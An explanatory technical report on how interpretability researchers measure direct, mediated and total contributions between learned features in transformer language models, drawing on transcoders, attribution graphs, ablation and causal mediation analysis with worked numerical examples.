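# Direct and total contributions of one learned feature to another in a neural network

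## Features, the residual stream and three kinds of contribution

A large language model is a neural network that splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to describe, in terms a person can follow, how such a network computes these scores from the text. Much of this research describes the computation as a circuit, a diagram whose nodes are features and whose arrows show how strongly an earlier feature affects a later one. Each feature is meant to stand for a single property of the text, such as "this word is a Polish surname" or "the next word starts with D".

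An early feature can affect a later one both directly and by changing intermediate features that affect the later one. Measuring only the direct effect often gives a different number from deleting the early feature and measuring how the later one changes. The two numbers can even have opposite signs. Understanding what each number measures requires knowing how the parts of a network pass information on.

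### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, which starts out as an embedding that depends only on the token. A stack of layers then works on this vector, and each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of neurons with a nonlinearity, works on one position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, with the token positions left out, layer $l$ does this:

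$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big).$$

The vector at any depth is therefore a running sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. A layer "reads" from the stream by applying a linear projection to it, and "writes" to it by adding its output.

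Whatever layer 3 writes is still in the sum at layer 20, unless some layer in between has written its negative. And because layer 20 reads linearly, what it reads splits into one term for each earlier writer. Layer 3 can thus act on layer 20 although nothing in layers 4 to 19 takes part. (Strictly, transformers rescale the vector before each layer reads it, by a factor that depends on the whole vector. The split is exact only if one holds that factor at the value it took on the prompt.)

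Attention heads fit the same picture once their attention patterns are given, because the transfer of information from one token to another is then linear too. A head's attention pattern determines which positions it takes information from, and the head applies a linear map to that information. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two operations are separable.

### What a feature is

Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second, sparse model on the network's activations and use its units as features. Each feature has an encoder vector, a threshold and a decoder vector. A feature's pre-activation is the inner product of its encoder vector with the network's activation vector, plus a constant. If the pre-activation exceeds the threshold, the feature is active and its activation is positive; otherwise its activation is zero. The feature's output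 is its decoder vector multiplied by its activation.

A feature's encoder vector is sometimes enough to tell what the feature responds to. Dunefsky and colleagues took a feature from the first MLP layer of the small model GPT-2 and computed the inner product of its encoder vector with every token's embedding. The tokens with the highest inner products were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

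Sparse models use different activation thresholds. Some use a ReLU, which sets negative pre-activations to zero. Others use a JumpReLU, which sets everything below a learned threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a Top-k rule, which keeps only the 1,024 features with the highest pre-activations in a layer active, so whether a feature fires depends on the other features' pre-activations as well as its own.

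What matters more for the tracing of effects is the job that the sparse model does. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector and rebuilds the same vector as a sum of a few active features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ its decoder vector, $b$ a constant and $\epsilon$ the part that the SAE fails to rebuild. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. An SAE feature describes a state. It marks a property as present at some point in the network, and it leaves open how the next MLP turns one state into another.

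That gap makes it hard to connect features across layers. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a Polish-surname feature before an MLP drives some feature after it. Dunefsky and colleagues ask whether an English-surname feature would also drive it on another prompt, and whether the Polish feature might sometimes fire without the later one. With SAEs, answering these questions requires analyzing thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of the connection changes from input to input.

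A transcoder avoids this problem because it is trained instead to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP in the network. Its features then approximately carry out the MLP's computation as well as describing it. For two transcoder features at the same token position, the contribution through the residual stream is the earlier feature's activation times the inner product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. This inner product, called the virtual weight, is the same for every prompt, so only the activation depends on the prompt. Transcoder features also seem no harder to understand than SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features.

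Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads at one layer and writes to the output of that layer's MLP and of all later ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains the motivation. If a piece of information persists through ten layers, each of ten separate transcoders will tend to learn its own feature for it, and a diagram will show ten nodes for the same information, where a CLT can use one feature.

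In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a CLT with 10 million features for an 18-layer language model. When they replaced the model's MLPs with the CLT, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, they therefore add the CLT's error back as a constant, so that every activation matches the original model's.

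### Ablation and patching

The obvious way to find out what a component does is to change its activation and see what happens. In an ablation, researchers run the network on a prompt but replace some activation with zero or with its average over a dataset before the rest of the computation proceeds. In activation patching, they replace it with its value from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, researchers can run it on "The Louvre is in", save the activations, and insert them one at a time into the Colosseum run. If an insertion shifts the model's output towards "Paris", that activation is involved in handling the landmark. Zeroing the activation instead would also disturb any other information it carried, such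 as the fact that the sentence is in English.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the mean to zero because zero has no special meaning for most activations. This objection is much weaker for sparse features. In the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, only about a hundred of the millions of features are active at a given token, so zero is a feature's usual value.

Ordinary ablation and patching change everything downstream of the component. Path patching lets the change reach only a chosen target, so it can separate A's direct effect on C from its effect through B.

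### Direct, mediated and total

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Features on the word "Digital" increased the activation of features for saying a D in the right place, and these increased the activation of features for saying "DAG". The example below simplifies this to three features, "Digital", "say D" and "say DAG", and assumes that "Digital" also affects "say DAG" without going through "say D". Its numbers are invented.

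On the normal run, "say DAG" has a pre-activation of 10. If we set the activation of "Digital" to zero and recompute everything after it, "say D" weakens and the pre-activation of "say DAG" drops to 4. The difference of 6 is the total contribution of "Digital" to "say DAG".

If we remove "Digital" again but hold "say D" at its value from the normal run, "say DAG" drops only to 8. This drop of 2 is the direct contribution, the part of the effect that doesn't pass through any intermediate feature.

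To measure the mediated contribution, we keep the direct input from "Digital" to "say DAG" unchanged and set "say D" to the lower value it takes when "Digital" is removed. "Say DAG" falls to 6, so the mediated contribution is 4. The direct and mediated contributions add up to the total here because the example is so simple.

"Say DAG" is active at the end of the prompt, several tokens after "Digital", so attention heads have to carry even the direct part of the contribution. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish residual-direct paths, which stay in the residual stream of one token, from attention-direct paths, which also run through heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) hold attention outputs at their normal values when they measure a direct effect, so under their definition nothing can act directly across token positions. The broader definition is standard in work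 on features, where a head with a given attention pattern is treated as part of the connection between features and only features count as intermediates.

Removing "Digital" may also change where later heads attend. Direct contributions leave out this effect, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) acknowledges about its own edge values. A total contribution includes it if the experimenter lets the attention patterns change. Ameisen and colleagues hold the patterns at their normal values in their interventions too, so they don't quite measure a total contribution in the full sense.

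In this report, a source's contribution to a target is the target's normal value minus its value without the source, so a positive contribution means that the source raises the target. McGrath et al. and Marks et al. subtract in the opposite order, so in their formulas a component that supports an output gets a negative score.

The other is whether to read the target before or after its threshold. All three contributions here refer to the pre-activation. Suppose "say DAG" has a JumpReLU with a threshold of 5. Its pre-activation falls from 10 to 4 when "Digital" goes, but its activation falls from 10 to 0. Read after the threshold, the direct, mediated and total contributions come to 2, 4 and 10, and the extra 4 belongs to neither route. Reading before the threshold avoids the jump, and it is also what makes direct contributions linear: Ameisen and colleagues state their linearity claim for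 pre-activations, and *Metonymic Circuits* makes the same claim for activations only on condition that the target has survived the Top-k selection. Intervention results, though, often come as activations. Ameisen and colleagues plot them as a fraction of the original activation, and they usually multiply the source by −1 instead of setting it to zero, which is a bigger push than removal. (The source and the intermediates act through their activations in any case, since a feature below its threshold writes nothing.)

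### Two meanings of "indirect effect"

Some papers in the wider literature use "indirect effect" for what looks like a total effect. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, explain it with the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their health. The drug therefore has a direct effect on their health and an indirect effect through the aspirin.

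In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron corresponds to the aspirin. In an example from Vig and colleagues, a model given the prompt "The nurse said that" assigns a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she". When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%. This shift is the total effect of changing the word. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, one keeps "nurse" in the prompt, sets the neuron to the value it would have had with "man", and measures how far the ratio of "he" to "she" moves.

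But this is just activation patching. When Marks and colleagues speak of the indirect effect of a feature, they mean the change in the model's output after they patch that feature, or set it to zero, and let the rest of the network respond. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) uses the phrase in the same way for MLP and attention outputs. The effect is indirect from the point of view of the prompt, which acts on the output through the feature. Take the feature itself as the starting point and the same measurement is its total effect, which is what McGrath and colleagues call it. They keep "indirect effect" for what a component does by way of later components, and that corresponds to the mediated contribution. (A further complication is that there are two versions of the mediation-analysis quantity, "pure" and "total", and *Testing Pre-trained Language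 Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that its authors and Vig's group computed different ones.)

### Which number belongs on the arrow?

Current feature diagrams mostly use the direct contribution. Ameisen and colleagues put it on the edges of their attribution graphs, which map the active features on a single prompt, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does the same for models that also take images. Ablation studies report something closer to the total contribution. The choice can matter. McGrath and colleagues measured both contributions for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the two agreed poorly in most layers.

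In the acronym example, if the arrow from "Digital" to "say DAG" is labeled 2, a reader who deletes "Digital" will expect "say DAG" to drop by 2 but will see it drop by 6. If the arrow is labeled 6 and the diagram also shows the route through "say D", the mediated 4 is counted twice. The dispute is over which of these numbers should label the arrow.

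## How a total contribution divides into direct and mediated parts

In the acronym example, the direct and mediated contributions added up to the total. They always do in a network that only adds up weighted inputs. Thresholds can make the sum differ from the total, so it helps to leave them out at first.

### Adding up the paths

In this example, a source feature A affects a target T both directly and through an intermediate M. A has an activation of 2. Its weight to T is 0.5, its weight to M is 1.5, and M's weight to T is 0.4. (If all three were transcoder features, these would be virtual weights.) We assume for now that M outputs the sum of its inputs. If A rises by 1, T rises by 0.5 through the direct link. M rises by 1.5, which adds another 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 to T, for a total of 1.1. Removing A lowers its activation by 2, so T falls by 2.2, of which 1.0 is direct and 1.2 is mediated.

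Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products gives the total contribution. This rule comes from statistics, where *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) cites a 1934 paper for it, and it is still the standard definition for linear causal models. In *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025), the direct effect is the coefficient on the arrow between two variables, the indirect effect is the sum of the products along all other paths, and the total effect is their sum.

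A matrix gives all the totals at once. Put the weight from node $i$ to node $j$ in row $j$ and column $i$ of a matrix $W$. With the nodes in the order A, M, T,

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1.5&0&0\\0.5&0.4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0.6&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^3=0.$$

The entries of $W$ are the direct effects. Squaring $W$ multiplies each weight into a node by each weight out of it, so $W^2$ holds the effects that pass through exactly one intermediate. $W^3$ holds those that pass through two, and so on. Since information in a single pass through the network only moves forward, the powers reach zero after finitely many steps. The total effects are therefore

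$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = (I-W)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. To check this, multiply $I + W + W^2 + \dots$ by $I - W$: everything cancels except $I$. The bottom left entry of the sum is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, as before. Tanaka, Yagishita and Miyakawa (2011), in *Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation Models*, give the formula in the equivalent form $(I-W)^{-1}W$ and credit it to work by Bollen and Sobel from 1987 and 1990.

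Using the inverse avoids having to list every path. Tanaka and colleagues give a six-variable model in which eight paths lead from the first variable to the last, one of them direct. If a source, 20 intermediates and a target were arranged in order, with each connected to every later one, over a million paths would lead from the source to the target.

The edges of an attribution graph can't simply be multiplied together in this formula, because each edge is a contribution that already includes its source's activation. In the example, A contributes 3 to M, and M contributes 1.2 to T. Their product, 3.6, is too large because it counts M's activation as well as A's. The correct calculation includes only A's activation, once, and gives 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. When Ameisen and colleagues sum over paths to decide which nodes of a graph to keep, they first drop the signs and rescale the edges into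 each node so that they sum to 1. The result ranks nodes by influence and doesn't give their total contributions.

A single edge may itself be a sum over paths. When A and T are at different tokens, Ameisen and colleagues expand the weight between them into a sum over all the routes from A's layer and position to T's. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through an attention head multiplies it by an attention weight and a fixed matrix. For linear models, *A Unified Graphical Criterion* calls this kind of sum a "controlled total effect", which adds up every path except those through a chosen set of variables. The direct contribution of A to T is the controlled total effect when the chosen set is all the features in between.

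### Gradient and ablation

Now M has its ReLU threshold again, and it also receives −1 from another input. On the normal run, M receives 3 from A, so its activation is 2. T receives 1.0 directly from A and 0.8 from M, for a total of 1.8.

A path through a nonlinearity has no fixed weight, but it does have a slope. By the chain rule, the derivative of T with respect to A is a sum over the same paths as before, except that each weight into an intermediate is now multiplied by the slope of that intermediate's nonlinearity. Writing $h$ for pre-activations and $a$ for activations,

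$$\frac{dh_T}{da_A} = w_{A\to T} + w_{A\to M}\, f'(h_M)\, w_{M\to T}.$$

More intermediates add more terms, and the matrix formula still holds if each entry of $W$ includes the slope of the node it leads to. Tanaka and colleagues describe the same split using derivatives. The direct effect is the partial derivative, which treats M as a constant, and the total effect is the total derivative. Both derivatives are constant in a linear model, but in any other model they depend on the point at which they are evaluated.

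The slope of a ReLU is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't. A path through active features therefore adds the product of its weights to the derivative, and a path through an inactive feature adds nothing. A JumpReLU has the same slopes, because its jump doesn't appear in the derivative. M is active here, so the derivative is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Multiplying by A's activation gives a total of 2.2 again, with a direct part of 1.0 and a mediated part of 1.2. This score is called gradient times activation.

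Ablation gives a different answer. Setting A to zero lowers M's pre-activation by 3, from 2 to −1. But M's activation falls only from 2 to 0, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. T loses 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 through M and 1.0 directly, for a total of 1.8.

| | Direct | Mediated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Ablation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The direct part is the same either way because the direct link is linear. The mediated parts differ because M switches off partway through the removal. Lowering A from 2 to 1 reduces T by 1.1, as the gradient predicts, but once A falls below two thirds, M is off and T falls by only 0.5 per unit of A.

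A's gradient score through M is 1.2, which is more than the 0.8 that M adds to T on this prompt, because M's other input contributes −1 × 0.4 = −0.4. The gradient scores add up to T's full value, since 1.0 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. Ablation scores don't. Removing the other input raises M to 3 and T to 2.2, so that input also scores −0.4 by ablation, and adding A's 1.8 gives only 1.4. Gradient times activation is therefore better for accounting for T's normal value, at least with ReLUs, and ablation is better for finding what T would be without A.

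Much of the appeal of gradients is that they need little computation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats the gradient score as a first-order approximation to activation patching. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, and patching needs a separate run for each one. The gradient method estimates the effects of patching all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass.

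They also found that the approximation fails when a nonlinearity is on a flat stretch in the normal run. The slope there is close to zero, so the estimate is too, even if the patch would push the nonlinearity off the flat stretch and have a large effect. In a 12-billion-parameter model, many of the components that the gradient method missed were the queries and keys from which attention heads compute their patterns, because an attention weight close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to small changes. Similarly, if A keeps a feature below its threshold, that feature's slope is zero, so the gradient doesn't show that removing A would switch the feature on.

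To fix this, Kramár and colleagues propose recomputing the attention pattern exactly and using the gradient only from there on. Recomputing M exactly gives the right answer in the example, because M falls by exactly 2, and 2 × 0.4 is 0.8. A deeper network, though, has more thresholds between M and the target, and each can cause the same error. Recomputing all of them exactly amounts to running the ablation.

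### After the target's threshold

So far T has been a pre-activation, and the direct and mediated parts have added up to the total under both methods. Suppose that T also receives −1.5 from elsewhere and has a ReLU. On the normal run its pre-activation is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, so its activation is also 0.3. The table shows the results of removing A's direct input to T, the part of M that depends on A (here all of M), both, or neither.

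| | M at 2, as on the normal run | M at 0, as without A |
|---|---|---|
| Direct input from A kept | pre-activation 0.3, activation 0.3 | pre-activation −0.5, activation 0 |
| Direct input from A removed | pre-activation −0.7, activation 0 | pre-activation −1.5, activation 0 |

Before the threshold is applied, removing the direct part lowers T by 1.0, removing the mediated part lowers it by 0.8, and removing both lowers it by 1.8. After the threshold, removing either part alone lowers T by 0.3, and so does removing both, so the parts add up to 0.6, twice the total. Gradient times activation still gives parts that add up, 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2, but that sum is more than seven times T's entire activation.

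This happens because T needs both inputs to exceed its threshold. Removing either one reduces T's activation to zero, so removing the other afterward has no effect on T.

Before the threshold, the direct and mediated parts can't interact, however many intermediates there are, because the direct contribution changes one term of a weighted sum and the mediated contribution changes the others. But the weights are fixed only if attention patterns and rescaling factors stay at their normal values. If removing A also changes where a head attends, M's weight to T may change along with M, and the two parts interact again.

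Even with everything else frozen, the exact split between the direct part and the mediated part as a whole doesn't extend to single paths. Suppose T feeds a later feature U with a weight of 1, and A and M reach U only through T. T is now an intermediate, and A acts on U along two paths, one through T alone and one through M and then T. Cutting either path lowers U's pre-activation by 0.3, and so does cutting both. A's total contribution to U's pre-activation still splits correctly into a direct part of 0 and a mediated part of 0.3, but cutting the paths one at a time can't divide that 0.3 between them.

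### Controlled and natural effects

Epidemiologists ran into this problem long before anyone traced features. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked how to separate the direct effect of an exposure on a disease from its effect through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first came out in 2001, gave definitions that work without linearity. His definitions compare a reference state with a changed one. Here the reference is the normal run and the change is the removal of A. Write $T(a,m)$ for the value of T when one sets A to $a$ and M to $m$, and $M(a)$ for the value that M takes by itself when A is $a$. With Pearl's signs reversed to match the convention used so far, the definitions are

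$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= T(2,M(2)) - T(0,M(0)),\\
\text{controlled direct effect at } m &= T(2,m) - T(0,m),\\
\text{natural direct effect} &= T(2,M(2)) - T(0,M(2)),\\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= T(2,M(2)) - T(2,M(0)).
\end{aligned}$$

The natural direct effect is the direct contribution, and the natural indirect effect is the mediated contribution.

To measure a controlled direct effect, the experimenter holds M at a chosen value instead of its normal one. The choice doesn't affect the result in a linear model, but it can in a nonlinear one. In Pearl's example, a drug works only in the presence of aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug's natural direct effect, starting from the untreated state, is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug. If a doctor prescribes aspirin with or without the drug, the controlled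 direct effect is positive. A's direct effect on T's activation also depends on the value of M. It is 0 when M is held at 0, 0.3 when M is held at 2, and 1.0 when M is held at 4. A's direct effect on T's pre-activation is 1.0 whatever the value of M.

There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing M at any value leaves the direct link from A to T active. Pearl instead deactivates the link itself, so T keeps receiving A's reference value while M responds to the new one. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes path patching as a deterministic version of the same idea.

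The amount by which the two natural effects fail to add up has a formula of its own. Adding them and subtracting the total leaves

$$\text{interaction} = T(2,M(2)) - T(0,M(2)) - T(2,M(0)) + T(0,M(0)),$$

so that the total equals direct plus mediated minus interaction. The four terms are the four cells of the table above. For activations the interaction is 0.3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.3, and the sum comes out right, as 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3. For pre-activations it is 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, call this quantity the mediated interaction. It vanishes if A has no effect on M, and also if A's direct effect is the same at both values of M.

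Starting from the run without A and adding the parts back separately can miss a contribution instead of counting it twice. T stays at 0 if only the direct input or only M is put back, but rises to 0.3 with both. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example with this structure. A drug activates a protein in the body, and the drug and the active protein then attack the disease together. Neither works without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug cures people.

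"Pure" and "total" natural effects also differ in their starting point. According to *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, a natural direct effect is pure if the mediator has the value it takes without the exposure, and total if it has the value it takes with the exposure. A "total natural direct effect" is still a direct effect. For the activation of T, the pure direct and indirect effects are both 0, and the total direct and indirect effects are both 0.3.

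Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the pure direct effect plus the total indirect effect, and also the total direct effect plus the pure indirect effect. For example, a pure direct effect of 0 and a total indirect effect of 0.3 add up to 0.3, as do a total direct effect of 0.3 and a pure indirect effect of 0. In the first split, all of A's contribution to T is mediated, and in the second, all of it is direct. The splits differ only in which part includes the interaction, and nothing about the network favors either one. So when two reported parts add up to the total, that is no evidence that the split between them means much.

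Reporting the interaction separately seems more honest. VanderWeele's scheme, which Gao and colleagues build on, does this with four terms: the direct effect with the mediator fixed at a reference value, the effect of mediation alone, the interaction present even if the exposure doesn't change the mediator, and the mediated interaction. With "M off" as the reference value, T's activation of 0.3 is entirely mediated interaction. For T's pre-activation, the direct effect is 1.0, mediation alone is 0.8, and both interaction terms are zero.

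Vig and colleagues compared the effects for the ten attention heads with the largest indirect effects in GPT-2 small. The direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total, so the interactions between them were small. But the result covers only ten heads in one small model, and a single head may change the output too little for nonlinearities to matter much. Additivity is less likely to hold for features that determine whether a later feature crosses its threshold.

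### Computing the counterfactuals

These definitions are difficult to use in medicine. To find a natural direct effect for one patient, a researcher must combine the patient's treatment in one situation with the aspirin the same patient would have taken in another. Pearl, citing Robins and Greenland, notes that this would require testing the same people with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. Comparing two randomized groups doesn't solve the problem. Naimi et al. (2014) discuss "cross-world" counterfactuals and the independence assumptions researchers need to estimate them. Robins and Greenland conclude that if the exposure and the intermediate interact, the direct and indirect effects can't be separated even in a trial that randomly assigns both the exposure and a treatment that blocks the intermediate's effect.

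This is easy to do in a network because its weights are fixed, it keeps no trace of earlier runs, and a researcher can give it the same prompt repeatedly. Four runs fill in the whole table for a prompt: a normal run, a run without A, a run without A in which the researcher sets M back to 2, and a run with A in which the researcher sets M to 0. This requires no statistical assumptions or averaging over a population. Some of the combinations may never occur on real text (perhaps M is never active without A). The network can still compute them, but the results can be harder to interpret.

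Suppose that one intermediate, M₁, affects both T and a second intermediate, M₂. Gao and colleagues point out that certain path effects require M₁ to have two values at once, one for T and another for M₂, and that population data can't determine the outcome. In a network, T and M₂ can each receive a separate copy of M₁ with a different value.

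## The case for reporting direct contributions

Which number to put on an arrow depends on what the diagram is for. Dunefsky et al. and Ameisen et al. use direct contributions to explain why a feature is active on a prompt. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), a software library that computes attribution graphs for open models with up to 27 billion parameters, also uses them. Other tools build on this library, including *CLT-Forge* (2026), which trains cross-layer transcoders and relies on circuit-tracer for its graphs.

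### A complete account of the target's input

In the acronym example, "say DAG" has a pre-activation of 10, of which "Digital" contributes 2 directly. Suppose that "say D" directly contributes another 5 and all other sources together contribute 3. These direct contributions add up to the whole pre-activation. The total contributions add up to more. Removing "Digital" lowers the pre-activation by 6, removing "say D" lowers it by 5, and removing everything else lowers it by 3 (if the other sources don't affect "Digital" or "say D"). The sum is 14 because the 4 that "Digital" contributes indirectly is counted twice.

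Direct contributions add up in this way however many features are active and whatever their signs. A researcher who has listed contributions worth 7 out of 10 knows that 3 are still missing. Total contributions offer no such check. (Gradient-based totals do add up over a set of starting points, such as the tokens of the prompt, but not once the features in between are on the list.)

The sum is exact only if the list includes everything that writes to the residual stream, so Ameisen and colleagues count token embeddings and the transcoder's errors as sources along with the features. The resulting account can be complete and still explain very little. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal back any further.

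### Computing an edge

Let $a_s$ be the source's activation, $d_s^{\ell}$ the decoder vector with which it writes to the MLP output of layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector. The source reads at layer $\ell_s$ and the target at layer $\ell_t$. In Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs, the edge between them is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} e_t^{\top} J_{\ell}\, d_s^{\ell}.$$

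The matrix $J_\ell$ is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. It converts a small change in the residual stream at the source's token, just after layer $\ell$, into the resulting change at the point where the target reads. Ameisen and colleagues compute it with the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization factors fixed at their values from the normal run.

Holding the MLP outputs fixed makes the edge direct. Features act only through MLP outputs, so if these can't change, no intermediate feature can pass on the source's effect. With the attention patterns and normalization factors also fixed, the rest of the computation is linear, so the derivative gives the exact effect of a change of any size. However, fixing the attention patterns leaves out the source's effect on where heads attend. The target's pre-activation is then the sum of its incoming edges, plus its constant term if it has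 one.

The only routes left are the residual stream and the attention heads. For two features at the same token, and leaving normalization aside, the Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a part $J_\ell^{\text{attn}}$ for routes through heads. The edge splits accordingly:

$$A_{s\to t} = \underbrace{a_s\Big(\sum_{\ell} d_s^{\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t}_{\text{residual-direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{a_s\sum_{\ell} e_t^{\top} J_\ell^{\text{attn}}\, d_s^{\ell}}_{\text{attention-direct}}.$$

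Between different tokens the residual-direct part is zero.

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. A source in layer 3 has an activation of 2 and writes in the direction (1, 0) at layer 3 and (0.5, 1) at layer 4, which add up to (1.5, 1). A target in layer 5 at the same token has the encoder vector (1, −0.5). The inner product is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and multiplying it by the activation gives a residual-direct part of 2. One head in layer 5 also attends to this token with weight 0.4, and its matrix swaps the two coordinates. The head turns (1.5, 1) into (0.4, 0.6), whose inner product with the encoder vector is 0.1. Multiplying by the activation again gives an attention-direct part of 0.2, so the whole edge is 2.2.

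In practice, researchers don't build the matrices. They start with the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads, then propagate it backward through the network with the nonlinear parts held fixed. This produces a vector for every earlier layer and token. The source's edge is the inner product of that vector with what the source writes there, summed over the layers it writes to. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains that a single backward pass therefore gives all the edges into a target. Finding the total contributions to the same target by ablation would require a separate run for each source.

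The saving in computation is smaller for a whole graph, because ablating one source shows its total effect on every target at once. A full set of ablations therefore also takes about one run per feature. The gradient method also estimates all the total contributions to a target in one backward pass, but only the direct contributions are exact under the conditions just described.

A 20-token prompt with about a hundred active features per token has about 2,000 targets. By default, circuit-tracer processes them in batches of 256 and includes at most 7,500 features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output and compute the edges into the most influential features first.

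### Working backward from a feature

Once the sources of a target are known, a researcher can ask the same question about each of them. Dunefsky and colleagues do this with a simple substitution. Suppose that feature $i$, with encoder vector $e_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, contributes to target $t$. They replace the target's encoder vector with

$$(e_t\cdot d_i)\,e_i.$$

The inner product of this new vector with anything written earlier gives the part of that earlier output that reaches $t$ through $i$. For an earlier feature $j$, this is $a_j\,(d_j\cdot e_i)(d_i\cdot e_t)$. A step through an attention head multiplies the vector by the transpose of the head's matrix and by the attention weight. Dunefsky and colleagues keep only the strongest paths after each step and then merge them into one graph, which counts any segment shared by several paths only once.

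Direct contributions can thus be parts of a longer explanation, but the products are gradient scores, which can differ from the effect of removing $j$.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by choosing features at random in GPT-2 small and working out what they responded to without looking at the text that activated them. One feature, in the ninth layer, was strongly active at token 37 of one passage. Much of its input there came from first-layer features whose encoder vectors matched variants of the semicolon. Attention heads also carried contributions from a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967 at token 36, a surname feature at token 35 and a feature for opening parentheses at token 31. The researchers guessed that the ninth-layer feature responded to semicolons in citations, and a second passage supported this guess. They then looked at the passages that activated the feature most,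 which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

That result is impressive for a method that had no access to the words, but it is one of a few case studies, and another went less well. The researchers traced a feature to inputs for "caught", "captured" and "catch" and guessed that it responded to past-tense synonyms of "catch". The most activating passages all used "caught" as a participle, and none contained the synonyms. The feature's activation was about 20 on "He was caught" but only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced the earlier MLPs, the two activations were 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders had lost most of the distinction, so an exact account of the feature's input from them would also miss most of it.

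Exact edges don't guarantee that the transcoders are faithful to the model, but transcoders do seem to be about as faithful as SAEs. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced an MLP's output with that of a transcoder or an SAE in three language models, the transcoders did as well or better at the same sparsity, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two with identical training setups in an image-generating model, and transcoders matched SAEs or did modestly better across six configurations.

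### Weights that hold for every prompt

The residual-direct part of an edge is the source's activation times the virtual weight, which for a cross-layer transcoder is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t.$$

The normalization factor varies across prompts, but it is the same for all the residual-direct inputs to a target at a given token, so it doesn't change their ranking. A researcher can compute the virtual weight without running the model on any text, and can use it to investigate what else could activate the target, which a graph for one prompt can't show.

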